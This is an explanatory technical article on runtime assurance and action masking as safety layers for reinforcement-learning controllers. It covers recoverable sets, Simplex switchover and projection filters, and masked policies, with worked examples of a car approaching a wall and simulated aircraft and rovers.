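# Runtime assurance and action masking as safety mechanisms for reinforcement-learning controllers

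## Learned controllers and safety constraints

A controller, such as an aircraft's autopilot or a car's cruise control, reads a machine's sensors and sets its actuators. Engineers have mostly designed controllers by hand, from the equations of the machine's motion. Reinforcement learning instead develops a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The result is typically a neural network that works well in the situations that came up during training, but that nobody can check line by line. Runtime assurance and action masking are external safeguards for such a controller, so engineers can use them without understanding the network. Both require an exact definition of which situations are dangerous, and much of the work on such definitions predates modern machine learning.

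### Learning by trial and error

At each time step the machine is in some *state* $s$, such as a car's position and speed. The controller applies an *action* $a$, such as a brake pressure, the machine moves to a new state $s'$, and the training program returns a *reward* $r$, a number that is high when the task goes well. The *policy* $\pi$ is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. Control engineers call the agent the controller and its environment the plant, and they use costs in place of rewards, according to Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

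Training looks further ahead than the next reward. It maximises the expected *return*,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. The *value function* $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under a given policy, and the *Q function* $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. Some algorithms estimate Q from experience, moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state, and then pick the action with the highest Q. Others adjust the policy's parameters directly, so that actions which turned out better than expected become more probable.

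A reinforcement learner has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict. The simplest method is to take a random action a small fraction of the time. The learner can distinguish a harmless action from one that causes a crash only by the reward that follows. This is tolerable in a simulator, but much less so for an industrial robot arm that shares a factory floor with people. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) use that example in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* to explain why most training happens in simulation. They add that a policy trained in simulation can behave badly on the real machine.

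The distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms matters a good deal for safety layers. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from actions that its current policy chose. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from actions from other sources, such as an older version of the policy or a human demonstrator.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard on-policy method. PPO runs the current policy for a while, makes several passes of updates over the data, and then collects a fresh batch. Each update uses the ratio of the new policy's probability for a recorded action to the old policy's, which assumes that the old policy chose that action. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy method that stores past steps in a replay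 buffer and learns from them repeatedly. The deep Q-network (DQN) of *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) does the same and chooses from a fixed list of actions. When a safety layer replaces a proposed action, the data contains an action that the policy did not choose. An off-policy learner can use such data unchanged, but the data violates the assumption behind an on-policy update such as PPO's.

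Both on-policy and off-policy methods are in current use. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) describes PPO, an on-policy method, as the dominant algorithm for training legged robots across thousands of parallel simulations. It reports that SAC, an off-policy method, had consistently done worse in this setting, partly because its early exploration was badly calibrated. But tuned off-policy methods have been catching up. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) used two of them to train walking policies for real humanoid robots on a single graphics card.

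### Safe now, and safe from now on

A safety rule usually starts as a condition on the present state. The car must not touch the wall; two aircraft in formation must stay at least 30 metres apart. Write each rule as a function $\varphi_i(s)$ that is zero or positive when the state obeys it. The *admissible set* is then the set of states that violate no constraint now:

$$A = \{\, s : \varphi_i(s) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

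A system can satisfy its safety constraints now and still be unable to avoid violating them later. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything, but braking cannot prevent a collision.

What the designer needs is a smaller set, the *recoverable set* $R$: admissible states from which some action leads back into the same set. In symbols, with $f(s,a)$ for the state that follows $s$ under action $a$,

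$$R \subseteq A, \quad \text{and for every } s \in R \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } f(s,a) \in R.$$

The definition is recursive. From any state in $R$, some action leads to another state in $R$, so the system can stay in $R$ indefinitely. Control theorists call such a set control invariant.

For the car, the recoverable states are those in which the distance $d$ to the wall is at least the stopping distance $v^2/2b$, where $v$ is the speed and $b$ is the maximum deceleration. Full braking keeps the car in this set because each metre travelled shortens the remaining distance and the stopping distance by the same amount. If the maximum deceleration is 8 m/s², the car needs about 125 metres to stop from 100 miles per hour (44.7 m/s).

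Hamilton and colleagues print a weaker condition than the standard definition, requiring only that some action lead to a next state in the *admissible* set, $f(s,a) \in A$. If the same car is 50 metres from the wall and its controller acts ten times a second, one step of full braking leaves it more than 45 metres away. That next state is admissible, so the weaker condition accepts the current one, even though a collision is already certain. It would reject the car's state only when the wall was about 4.4 metres away, some 120 metres too late. This looks like a slip in one line, since the paper calls the set control invariant and Hobbs, an author of both papers, gives the standard definition in the tutorial. But a safety layer built from the printed line would have no safety guarantee.

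Applying the weaker condition repeatedly yields the largest recoverable set, at least when there are finitely many states. The algorithm starts with the admissible set and deletes every state from which all actions lead outside it. The remaining states satisfy the weaker condition, that the system can survive one more step. The algorithm then applies the same test to the smaller set, and repeats until a pass deletes nothing. The states that are left form the largest recoverable set. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) lists its names in different fields: the maximal controlled invariant set, the viability kernel, and the winning region of a safety game. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) points out that failure follows in finite time from any state outside this set.

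Designers rarely have the largest recoverable set, because the work of constructing and verifying an invariant set grows steeply with the number of state variables. In practice they use a smaller set that an engineer could verify, so a state outside it may be safe even though nobody has shown that it is. To avoid the growth in work, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) simulates a backup policy forward from the current state instead of computing the set in advance. It tests the method on systems with up to ten state variables.

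The same gap exists between safe actions and certified ones. A *certified action* is one that a safety check has verified will keep the system in the recoverable set. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) allow the check to reject a safe action but never to accept an unsafe one. A *permissive* check rejects few safe actions and a *conservative* one rejects many. When an action's outcome is uncertain, every possible next state must lie in the set, so more uncertainty means fewer certified actions. These guarantees depend on an accurate model of the machine. If the real brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 8, the car needs 200 metres to stop and the set computed above is wrong.

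### Penalties, cost limits and hard constraints

A designer can ask a learning algorithm for safety in several ways, and they differ in what they allow.

The simplest safety mechanism is a *violation penalty*, an amount subtracted from the training reward whenever the system breaks a constraint. Training then trades safety off against everything else in the reward, so under any finite penalty, a small enough risk of violation is still worth taking for extra reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 1 extra unit of reward but causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts. With a penalty of 1,000, the expected loss is 0.1, so the policy with the highest return takes the shortcut. A penalty of 100,000 would rule out this shortcut but still allow one that earns the same reward and crashes once in a million attempts.

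In practice, the learner also finds out about the penalty only by incurring it. Hobbs and colleagues cite commercial aviation's threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure, which is one in a billion flight hours. A training run of ordinary length is very unlikely to include an event that rare, and if the event never occurs, the penalty has no effect on the learned policy. Very large penalties also tend to produce policies that hardly attempt the task.

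A more principled approach separates safety from reward. In a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) each step has a cost $c$ as well as a reward, for instance 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and the policy must keep the expected total cost under a limit $\xi$:

$$\max_\pi V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \xi,$$

where $V_r^\pi$ and $V_c^\pi$ are the expected discounted sums of reward and cost. The designer no longer has to guess how many units of reward a crash is worth. But the connection with penalties is close. As Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain, when reward and cost have the same discount factor the two sums combine into the value of a single penalised reward, $r - \lambda c$. Many algorithms for this problem exploit that and adjust the weight $\lambda$ during training until the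 policy meets the limit.

The limit applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it despite rare, serious failures. A common limit in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated test tasks, is a cost of 25 per episode. Nine episodes with no cost and one with a cost of 250 meet it exactly. *ProSh* (2025) gives a small example in which the limit is 0.5 and the best policy that respects it takes the costly action half the time, at random. By that standard, a safeguard that blocked the costly action altogether would be needlessly strict. A limit on the *probability* of any violation during an episode is closer to what people usually mean by safety, but a limit of 0.01 still allows one failed episode in a hundred.

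A *hard constraint* must hold at every step. Yun and colleagues state it for every trajectory and every starting state of interest, so safe episodes cannot offset a violation in another. The recoverable set was designed for this requirement, since a system can stay admissible indefinitely only from a state in such a set.

In theory, setting the cost limit to zero rules out violations, because costs are never negative and an expected cost of zero means that violations have probability zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested this in *SB-TRPO* on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, using their own algorithm and ten established ones and training each policy for 20 million steps. On an easy task that only required the robot to respect a speed limit, several methods finished every episode without a violation. On the two tasks that involve reaching goals among hazards, no method completed more than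 89% of episodes without a violation, and the policies that reached 89% earned negative reward, so they also did the job badly. The new algorithm earned positive reward on these two tasks and completed about two-thirds of episodes without a violation. Wagner and colleagues partly attribute the remaining violations to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates, which affect all the methods, and recommend adding safeguards at deployment.

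So stating the requirement strictly does not make a learner meet it. Cost limits are still useful. Wagner and colleagues consider them appropriate for battery use or wear, where occasionally exceeding the limit does little harm, and Krasowski and colleagues say the main advantage of cost limits is that they need no explicit model of the system. A hard guarantee does need a model, whatever the learning algorithm, and that model must cover everything the real machine might do that affects safety.

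### After the choice or before it

When a model of the system is available, a mechanism separate from the learned policy can enforce the safety constraint on each action. *Runtime assurance* (RTA) checks an action after the policy proposes it. A *monitor* decides whether the action is acceptable. If it is not, the RTA layer either hands control to a simpler, trusted *backup controller* (a *switchover*) or substitutes the nearest acceptable action (a *projection*). Both are *overrides*, because the executed action differs from the proposed one. An *action mask* restricts the options in each state before the policy chooses, so the policy can select only permitted actions and there is nothing to override. The literature uses the word "shield" for both RTA and action masks. Hobbs and colleagues stress that an RTA layer treats the policy as a black box, so engineers can retrain or replace the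 policy without verifying the safety layer again. The safety guarantee then depends on the monitor, the backup controller and the model behind them.

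## How runtime assurance hands control to a backup

Engineers first combined an untrusted controller, a monitor and a trusted backup about thirty years ago, so that they could update the software of a running factory without the risk that a bug would stop production or damage the equipment.

### From software upgrades to learned policies

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had developed a better process and demonstrated it on a pilot line. The plant never adopted it because the technician who wrote the control programs had left the company, and the last attempt to change them had brought production down.

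Critical systems often run the same program on several computers and follow the majority, which makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the others outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* in response. It allows the programs to produce different outputs as long as they all meet the same safety requirements, so new software can run the machine while a simple safety controller stands ready to take over. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and inserted any bugs they liked, and their changes could improve the pendulum's control but not worsen it. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues,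 1998) applied the idea to a deposition process used in making semiconductors.

Sha later summed up the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with two sorting programs, an unverifiable fast one and a verified slow one. Checking that a list is in order takes a single pass, so the system runs the fast program, checks the result, and uses the slow program if the result is wrong or late. A controller's output is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command is correct. But the system can still safely execute a command that leads to a state the simple controller can handle. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has new, sophisticated control software and a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. The new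 software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise.

Runtime assurance does not depend on how the complex controller works inside, so that controller can be a neural network. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the learned controller can control the machine only while the runtime assurance mechanism allows it, and the backup need not be able to do the same job. For a car, a backup that can only stop it is enough. However, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to deep-learning components, notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

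### One control cycle

At every time step, a runtime assurance (RTA) layer goes through the same sequence:

1. The policy observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a_\pi$.
2. The RTA layer uses a model of the machine to predict the next state, $f(s, a_\pi)$.
3. The monitor checks whether the predicted state is in the recoverable set $R$.
4. If it is, the machine executes $a_\pi$. Otherwise the RTA layer substitutes another action.

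The monitor checks the state that the proposal would lead to, so when it rejects a proposal, the machine is still in $R$ and the backup can keep it safe. If the monitor accepts the proposal, the next state is also in $R$. Either way, the machine starts the next cycle in $R$, so by induction it stays there.

A popular shortcut is to simulate the untrusted controller for a few seconds and switch to the backup only if the simulation shows a violation. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) show why this fails with a three-state example in which the untrusted controller's first move leads to a state that is admissible but not recoverable. A longer simulation does not solve the problem, because one can always construct a system that becomes unrecoverable even earlier.

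Monitors differ in how they represent $R$. An *explicit* monitor uses a set that engineers computed in advance and stored as a function $h$:

$$R = \{\, s : h(s) \ge 0 \,\}.$$

The check then takes one evaluation of $h$. An *implicit* monitor has no such function. It simulates the backup controller forward from the predicted state and accepts the proposal if the backup would succeed. Write $\Phi_k(s)$ for the state after $k$ steps under the backup, starting from $s$. Then

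$$R = \{\, s : \Phi_k(s) \in A \text{ for } k = 0, \dots, N-1, \text{ and } \Phi_N(s) \in B \,\},$$

where $A$ is the admissible set and $B$ is a small part of it in which the backup can remain forever. For a car, $B$ could be all the positions in which it is standing still short of the wall. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, but it can circle, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. Because the simulation has to end in $B$, a few seconds of it are enough to establish safety for all later time. Hamilton and colleagues print the formula without the condition on the endpoint, which is sound only if the simulation covers the rest of the operation or the backup has finished its manoeuvre by then.

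Hobbs and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between work done in advance and work done during operation. An implicit monitor avoids computing a large set, and it adapts more easily when the surroundings change because engineers need only update the simulation. However, errors in the model add up, so a long simulated recovery is less reliable than a short one.

The RTA layer also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. With $\beta(s)$ for the backup's action, *switchover* is

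$$a_{\text{exec}} = \begin{cases} a_\pi & \text{if } f(s, a_\pi) \in R, \\ \beta(s) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and *projection* is

$$a_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_a \| a - a_\pi \| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s,a) \in R.$$

Projection leaves an acceptable proposal unchanged, because the nearest acceptable action is the proposal itself. Switchover requires the backup's own action to keep the machine in $R$, while projection requires only that some available action does so. Suppose a car is too close to an obstacle to stop but could still steer around it. If the backup can only brake, this state is not recoverable under switchover, but it can be under a projection that includes steering.

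Either kind of monitor can work with either rule, which makes four designs. Hamilton and colleagues call the switchover designs explicit and implicit Simplex, and the projection designs explicit and implicit ASIF (active set-invariance filter). The applications below come from a survey by Hobbs and colleagues.

| | Switchover | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit monitor** | Looks up the predicted state in a stored set and runs the backup if it is outside. Used for lane keeping and aircraft conflict resolution. | Finds the nearest action that satisfies constraints derived from a stored set. Used for lane keeping and robot swarms. |
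| **Implicit monitor** | Simulates the backup from the predicted state and runs it if the proposal fails. Used for ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft. | Finds the nearest action that satisfies constraints derived from simulated backup trajectories. Used for a Segway and for aircraft collision avoidance. |

### A car approaching a wall

A car is 20 m from a wall and approaching it at 13 m/s. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller makes a decision every 0.5 s. The stopping distance is $13^2/(2 \times 5) = 16.9$ m, so the state is recoverable with 3.1 m to spare.

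If the car holds an acceleration $a$ for half a second, its new speed and distance are

$$v' = 13 + 0.5a, \qquad d' = 13.5 - 0.125a.$$

The new state is recoverable if $d' \ge v'^2/10$. Substituting and rearranging gives

$$a^2 + 57a + 136 \le 0,$$

which holds for $a$ between about −54.5 and −2.5. The car cannot brake harder than 5 m/s², so the certified accelerations run from −5 to about −2.5 m/s².

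Now suppose the policy proposes +2 m/s². That would put the car 13.25 m from the wall at 14 m/s, but it needs 19.6 m to stop. An explicit monitor compares the two distances and rejects the proposal. An implicit monitor simulates full braking from the predicted state. After one second of simulated braking, the car is 1.75 m from the wall and still moving at 9 m/s, and it hits the wall a fraction of a second later. If the simulation stopped at one second and placed no condition on the final state, the monitor would accept the proposal.

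Switchover replaces +2 with −5. Half a second later, the car is 14.1 m from the wall at 10.5 m/s and can stop with 3.1 m to spare. Projection replaces +2 with −2.5, the nearest certified value. The car is then 13.8 m from the wall at 11.75 m/s and needs that full distance to stop. At the next decision, the only certified action is effectively full braking. Projection's first correction is smaller, but here it only delays hard braking by half a second. If the policy keeps proposing +2, the car stops almost touching the wall. Designers therefore usually keep a buffer inside the recoverable set.

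The filters that Hobbs and colleagues describe intervene more gradually, because they also limit how fast the safety margin may shrink. Their condition is

$$\dot h(s,a) + \alpha(h(s)) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $a$, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from the boundary the margin may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. For the car, take $h = d - v^2/2b$, with $b$ the maximum deceleration, and $\alpha(h) = \kappa h$. The condition becomes

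$$a \le b\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

At 13 m/s with $\kappa = 1$ per second, the filter starts to reduce a proposed acceleration of +2 when the car is 35 m from the wall. With $\kappa = 5$, it starts at about 20.5 m and then has to act more abruptly. The formula assumes that the controller updates continuously. At 20 m, $\kappa = 5$ would allow an acceleration of almost +1, and a car that held it for half a second could no longer stop in time. A controller that updates only every half second needs a check on the next state, like the one above.

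When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, finding the nearest acceptable action is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that for other machines the problem can become non-convex, which makes it hard to guarantee that the solver will finish within the control period. Switchover avoids this difficulty because the backup's action is always available.

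### Giving control back

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture*, by Phan, Grosu and colleagues, the original Simplex designs kept a rejected controller disabled until a person re-enabled it. That suits a trial of new factory software, but a delivery robot would be of little use if one bad proposal stopped it for good.

An *unlatched*, or reversible, switch automatically returns control to the policy as soon as the monitor accepts the policy's proposals again. A *latched* switch keeps the backup in charge until a separate release condition holds. The F-16's ground-collision system is latched, since it continues its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course. Other latched systems keep the backup in charge until a human operator resets them.

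A reversible switch and a latch both keep the car safe, but the reversible switch gives passengers a much worse ride if the policy proposes +2 at every step. With the reversible switch, the backup brakes fully for two seconds, leaving the car 4 m from the wall at 3 m/s. One step of acceleration is now safe, so the monitor allows it. The backup then brakes for a second, the policy accelerates for another step, and the backup stops the car for the last time 30 cm from the wall. With a latch that held until the car was stationary, the backup would brake once and stop the car 3.1 m from the wall.

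*Chattering* is rapid switching between the policy and the backup. It happens when the policy repeatedly drives the machine towards the boundary of the recoverable set and the backup drives it away. The two controllers can output very different actions in nearly the same state, so the control signal can jump at every switch. Hobbs and colleagues list worn actuators and uncomfortable passengers among the consequences.

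One remedy is *hysteresis*, which places the boundary for returning control well inside the boundary for taking it away. Another is to blend the two actions as the machine nears the boundary, but Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel out. For example, the average of hard left and hard right is straight ahead. Hobbs and colleagues say that projection eliminates chatter because its output varies smoothly, while Jäger and colleagues say that small fluctuations near the boundary can still switch a constraint on and off. The car example suggests that much depends on the constraint. The plain one-step projection jumped from −2.5 to −5 in consecutive steps, whereas a filter with a small $\kappa$ would have begun to slow the car earlier.

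The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Phan and colleagues first described in 2019, was designed for learned controllers and has an explicit rule for returning control. In one version of the rule, the RTA layer simulates the policy for a number of steps and returns control if no new switchover would occur. In the other, it waits until the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. Their simulated rover uses this second version. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the backup takes over if a proposed action would bring the rover within 0.41 m of the nearest obstacle, and the policy gets control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five steps at top speed. The return rule affects how often control changes hands, but safety does not depend on it, because the monitor keeps checking every proposed action.

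Neural Simplex also retrains the policy while the backup is in control. The policy keeps making proposals in "shadow mode". The system simulates each one for a single step and adds the result to the training data, with a large intervention penalty if the monitor would have rejected it. Phan and colleagues ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points, and the backup took over in 456 of these runs. It was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one update to the policy. They then tested the policy without its backup on 1,000 starts:

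| | Before retraining | After 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unrecoverable proposal | 100 | 8 |
| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Runs that timed out | 35 | 22 |

Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates, presumably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover had met. All the runs used the same arrangement of obstacles, though, so the figures do not measure how well the improvement carries over to other arrangements. The rover also still failed in eight of 1,000 runs, so it still needed its monitor.

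In a second test, on a simulated artificial pancreas, the backup could only switch off the insulin pump, since nothing can remove insulin the patient has already received. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policy. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

### A backup that nobody has verified

Everything so far assumes that engineers have verified the backup. This is easy for a car that brakes in a straight line, but the best available backup for fifteen aircraft on crossing courses may itself be a neural network or a numerical optimiser. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that such a backup can be safe to use if the monitor checks each of its plans during operation.

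In each cycle, the policy proposes one command and the backup extends it into a complete plan. The monitor simulates the plan and accepts it only if it is *permanently safe*, meaning that it keeps the system admissible at every step, including all steps after the plan ends, when the system repeats the last command. If the monitor accepts the plan, it stores it and the system executes the policy's command. If the monitor rejects the plan or runs out of time to check it, the system executes the next command of the last stored plan.

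The safety proof is a short induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan. After it executes one command, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. So the system always has a safe plan, whatever the policy and the backup produce. The proof relies on the monitor, the model of the system and the initial plan. For a group of robots at rest, the initial plan can be to stay where they are.

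Miller and colleagues classify the architecture as safe only if every admissible state is also recoverable. That condition looks too strict, since the induction works without it. The induction does require a plan that is safe forever, and such plans may be hard to construct for some systems.

Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the policy keeps control throughout if all its proposals are recoverable and the backup and monitor are optimal, meaning they never miss an available safe plan. Real backups and monitors will miss some. A bad backup therefore reduces performance, because the system falls back on old plans more often, but it does not make the system unsafe.

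The main demonstration simulates groups of F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The backup is a set of neural networks designed to help one aircraft avoid another. When the networks alone controlled three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. With the monitor and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. Four aircraft were safe with or without the monitor. The networks alone kept them at least 5,342 feet apart, while the monitor allowed them to come as close as 1,600 feet and fly much straighter courses. With the monitor, fifteen aircraft came no closer than 1,500.5 feet.

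That last half-foot of margin shows how exactly the monitor's predictions matched the simulated aircraft. Real aircraft would deviate from the model, so the monitor would have to check a range of possible trajectories. Mehmood and colleagues did this for seven simulated robots with simple linear dynamics, and the check took about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 model is far more complex. A laptop simulated one aircraft at 55 times real speed, so it would simulate fifteen in sequence at less than four times real speed. With a decision every two seconds, the laptop could simulate only about seven seconds ahead, so a group of fifteen would probably need faster or parallel computation.

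### Fewer unnecessary switchovers

A monitor based on a recoverable set can reject actions that would not have led to failure. Miller and colleagues give a minimal example with a start state, a second state and a failure state. The untrusted controller could alternate between the start and the second state forever without failing. The backup is safe at the start but would cause a failure from the second state. The recoverable set for this backup therefore contains only the start, so the monitor blocks the move to the second state and never lets the untrusted controller act.

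An ideal switch would leave the untrusted controller in charge, but it would then have to rely on that controller to take the right action from the second state, where the backup could no longer help. So a switch can be less intrusive than the recoverable set allows only if its design depends on assumptions about what the untrusted controller will do next.

Miller and colleagues trained such a switch by reinforcement learning. Its only actions are to select the untrusted controller or the backup, and it earns a reward for each step on which it selects the untrusted one. It also incurs a violation penalty of

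$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^{n}(1-\gamma)},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $n$ is the number of states. They prove that with this penalty, if the system is deterministic and a safe way of switching exists, the switch with the highest return is safe. A finite penalty is enough here because a deterministic system offers no small risks to gamble on. For systems with random outcomes, the penalty must also grow as the least likely path becomes less probable.

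The theorem is hard to use directly because, with $\gamma = 0.995$ and 10,000 states, the penalty would be more than $10^{24}$ times the largest reward. Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states, $n$, with the length of a training episode, at most 400 steps, which reduces the penalty to about 1,500 times the largest reward. Their training algorithm does not guarantee the highest return either, so the evidence for safety comes from tests. The learned switch had no violations in 100 randomised runs on each of five simulated tasks, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% per task.

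They compared how much of the time each system left the untrusted controller in charge. The alternative was a switch that computes all the states the untrusted controller might reach:

| Task | Learned switch | Reachability-based switch |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 65% | 20% |
| Following a turning vehicle | 57% | 7% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% |
| Following an aircraft among obstacles | 89% | 48% |
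| Four followers at once | 47% | 54% |

The learned switch did better on three tasks and worse on two. The reachability-based switch used a true recoverable set only in the car-following task, so the other results are weak evidence of how a properly built monitor would compare. A more basic objection is that the learned switch is itself an unverified neural network and depends on the particular controller it was trained with. Engineers would have to train and test the switch again whenever they retrained the policy, which gives up one of the main advantages of runtime assurance.

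Jäger and colleagues make the monitor more permissive without giving up verification. Their wheeled robot must stay within 1 m of a planned path and has several verified backups with different settings, such as speed. For each backup and each range of path curvature, they compute in advance the states from which that backup will bring the robot back to the path. During operation, the monitor uses only the curvatures that lie ahead, so the set of recoverable states is larger than if it had to be valid for every possible bend. The monitor accepts a proposal if at least one backup could recover from the predicted state, and it records which one. If no backup could, the last one recorded takes over. Control returns to the high-performance controller once the robot's tracking error is well inside a smaller region around the path, which provides the hysteresis.

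On the robot's own computer, these decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The high-performance controller had learned by imitating recorded behaviour, but the monitor would work the same way with a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Predicting one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis. Those equations describe the real robot's motion only approximately, so Jäger and colleagues used a more detailed simulator to work out how much further ahead the monitor had to predict.

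## How action masks restrict the choice

An action mask can apply the same test as a runtime assurance monitor, but it tests the available actions before the policy chooses one. This changes how the policy learns and how much checking the computer has to do.

### Masking a list of actions

A policy network that chooses from a fixed list of actions outputs a score $\ell_a$ for each one. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

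$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}.$$

A mask sets the score of every forbidden action to minus infinity. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those actions drop out of both the numerator and the sum. With $m(s,a) = 1$ for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the masked policy is

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{m(s,a)\, e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\, e^{\ell_b}}.$$

Take the car from the previous section, 20 m from a wall at 13 m/s, where the certified accelerations run from −5 to about −2.5 m/s². Suppose its policy chooses from four accelerations:

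| Acceleration (m/s²) | Score | Probability without the mask | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| −3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.24 | 0 |
| +2 | 3 | 0.64 | 0 |

This policy would choose a dangerous action 88% of the time without the mask. When the mask is applied, the policy still chooses −3 about 2.7 times as often as −5, the same ratio as before.

Programs usually replace minus infinity with a large negative number. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives −100,000,000 as an example. This substitution can be unsafe if the mask forbids every action. All the scores are then equal, so the softmax gives each forbidden action the same probability, and the program picks one at random without reporting an error.

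The recoverable set prevents this only if the designer computed it for the actions on the list. Suppose the car's list contained −3, 0 and +2 m/s² but not −5. Braking at 3 m/s² would pass a check that assumes full braking is available later. But half a second later, only decelerations of about 4.4 m/s² or more would pass, and the list would have none. A masked policy may therefore need a backup controller too. The lane-changing system described in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) predicts all the places surrounding vehicles could occupy and masks any manoeuvre that would cross them. If no manoeuvre is left, an adaptive cruise controller takes over.

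A mask also needs more checks than a monitor. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the checking grows in proportion to the number of actions, whereas a layer with a fixed backup checks only the proposed action. They add that if the designer can verify only one or two actions per state, the policy has too few choices to learn properly.

### Masks in Q-learning

A Q-learning algorithm chooses actions by comparing Q values, so it has no action probabilities to renormalise. Krasowski and colleagues describe a masked deep Q-network that picks at random from the permitted set $P(s)$ when it explores and otherwise takes the permitted action with the highest Q value.

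The mask must also apply to the update. The target for each estimate includes the value of the best next action, and that action has to be a permitted one:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a' \in P(s')} Q(s', a').$$

Suppose the reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the permitted actions in the next state have Q values of 4 and 6. The target is $1 + 0.99 \times 6 = 6.94$. If the network also assigns a value of 10 to a forbidden action and the program takes the maximum over all actions, the target becomes 10.9. The learner will never take the forbidden action there, so experience will not correct the value of 10, and the error spreads to earlier states.

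*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) applies the mask in both places to avoid this optimistic bias. The learner controls a simulated hypersonic vehicle through its angle of attack and throttle, and stores its Q values in a table. An offline computation finds the recoverable set, and the mask permits only actions that keep the vehicle in it. The guarantee covers a finite set of abstract states, each standing for a range of real ones. It extends to the continuous flight model only if the check for each abstract state is valid throughout its range.

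### Legal moves and safe actions

Masks became common in game-playing programs, where they are used for efficiency. The game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions by one count, but most are illegal at any given moment. For example, a player cannot buy an item without enough gold. Huang and Ontañón studied this kind of mask in a small strategy game, where it rules out selecting a unit that does not exist or belongs to the opponent. The game's code defines which moves are legal, so building the mask does not require proving anything about future states.

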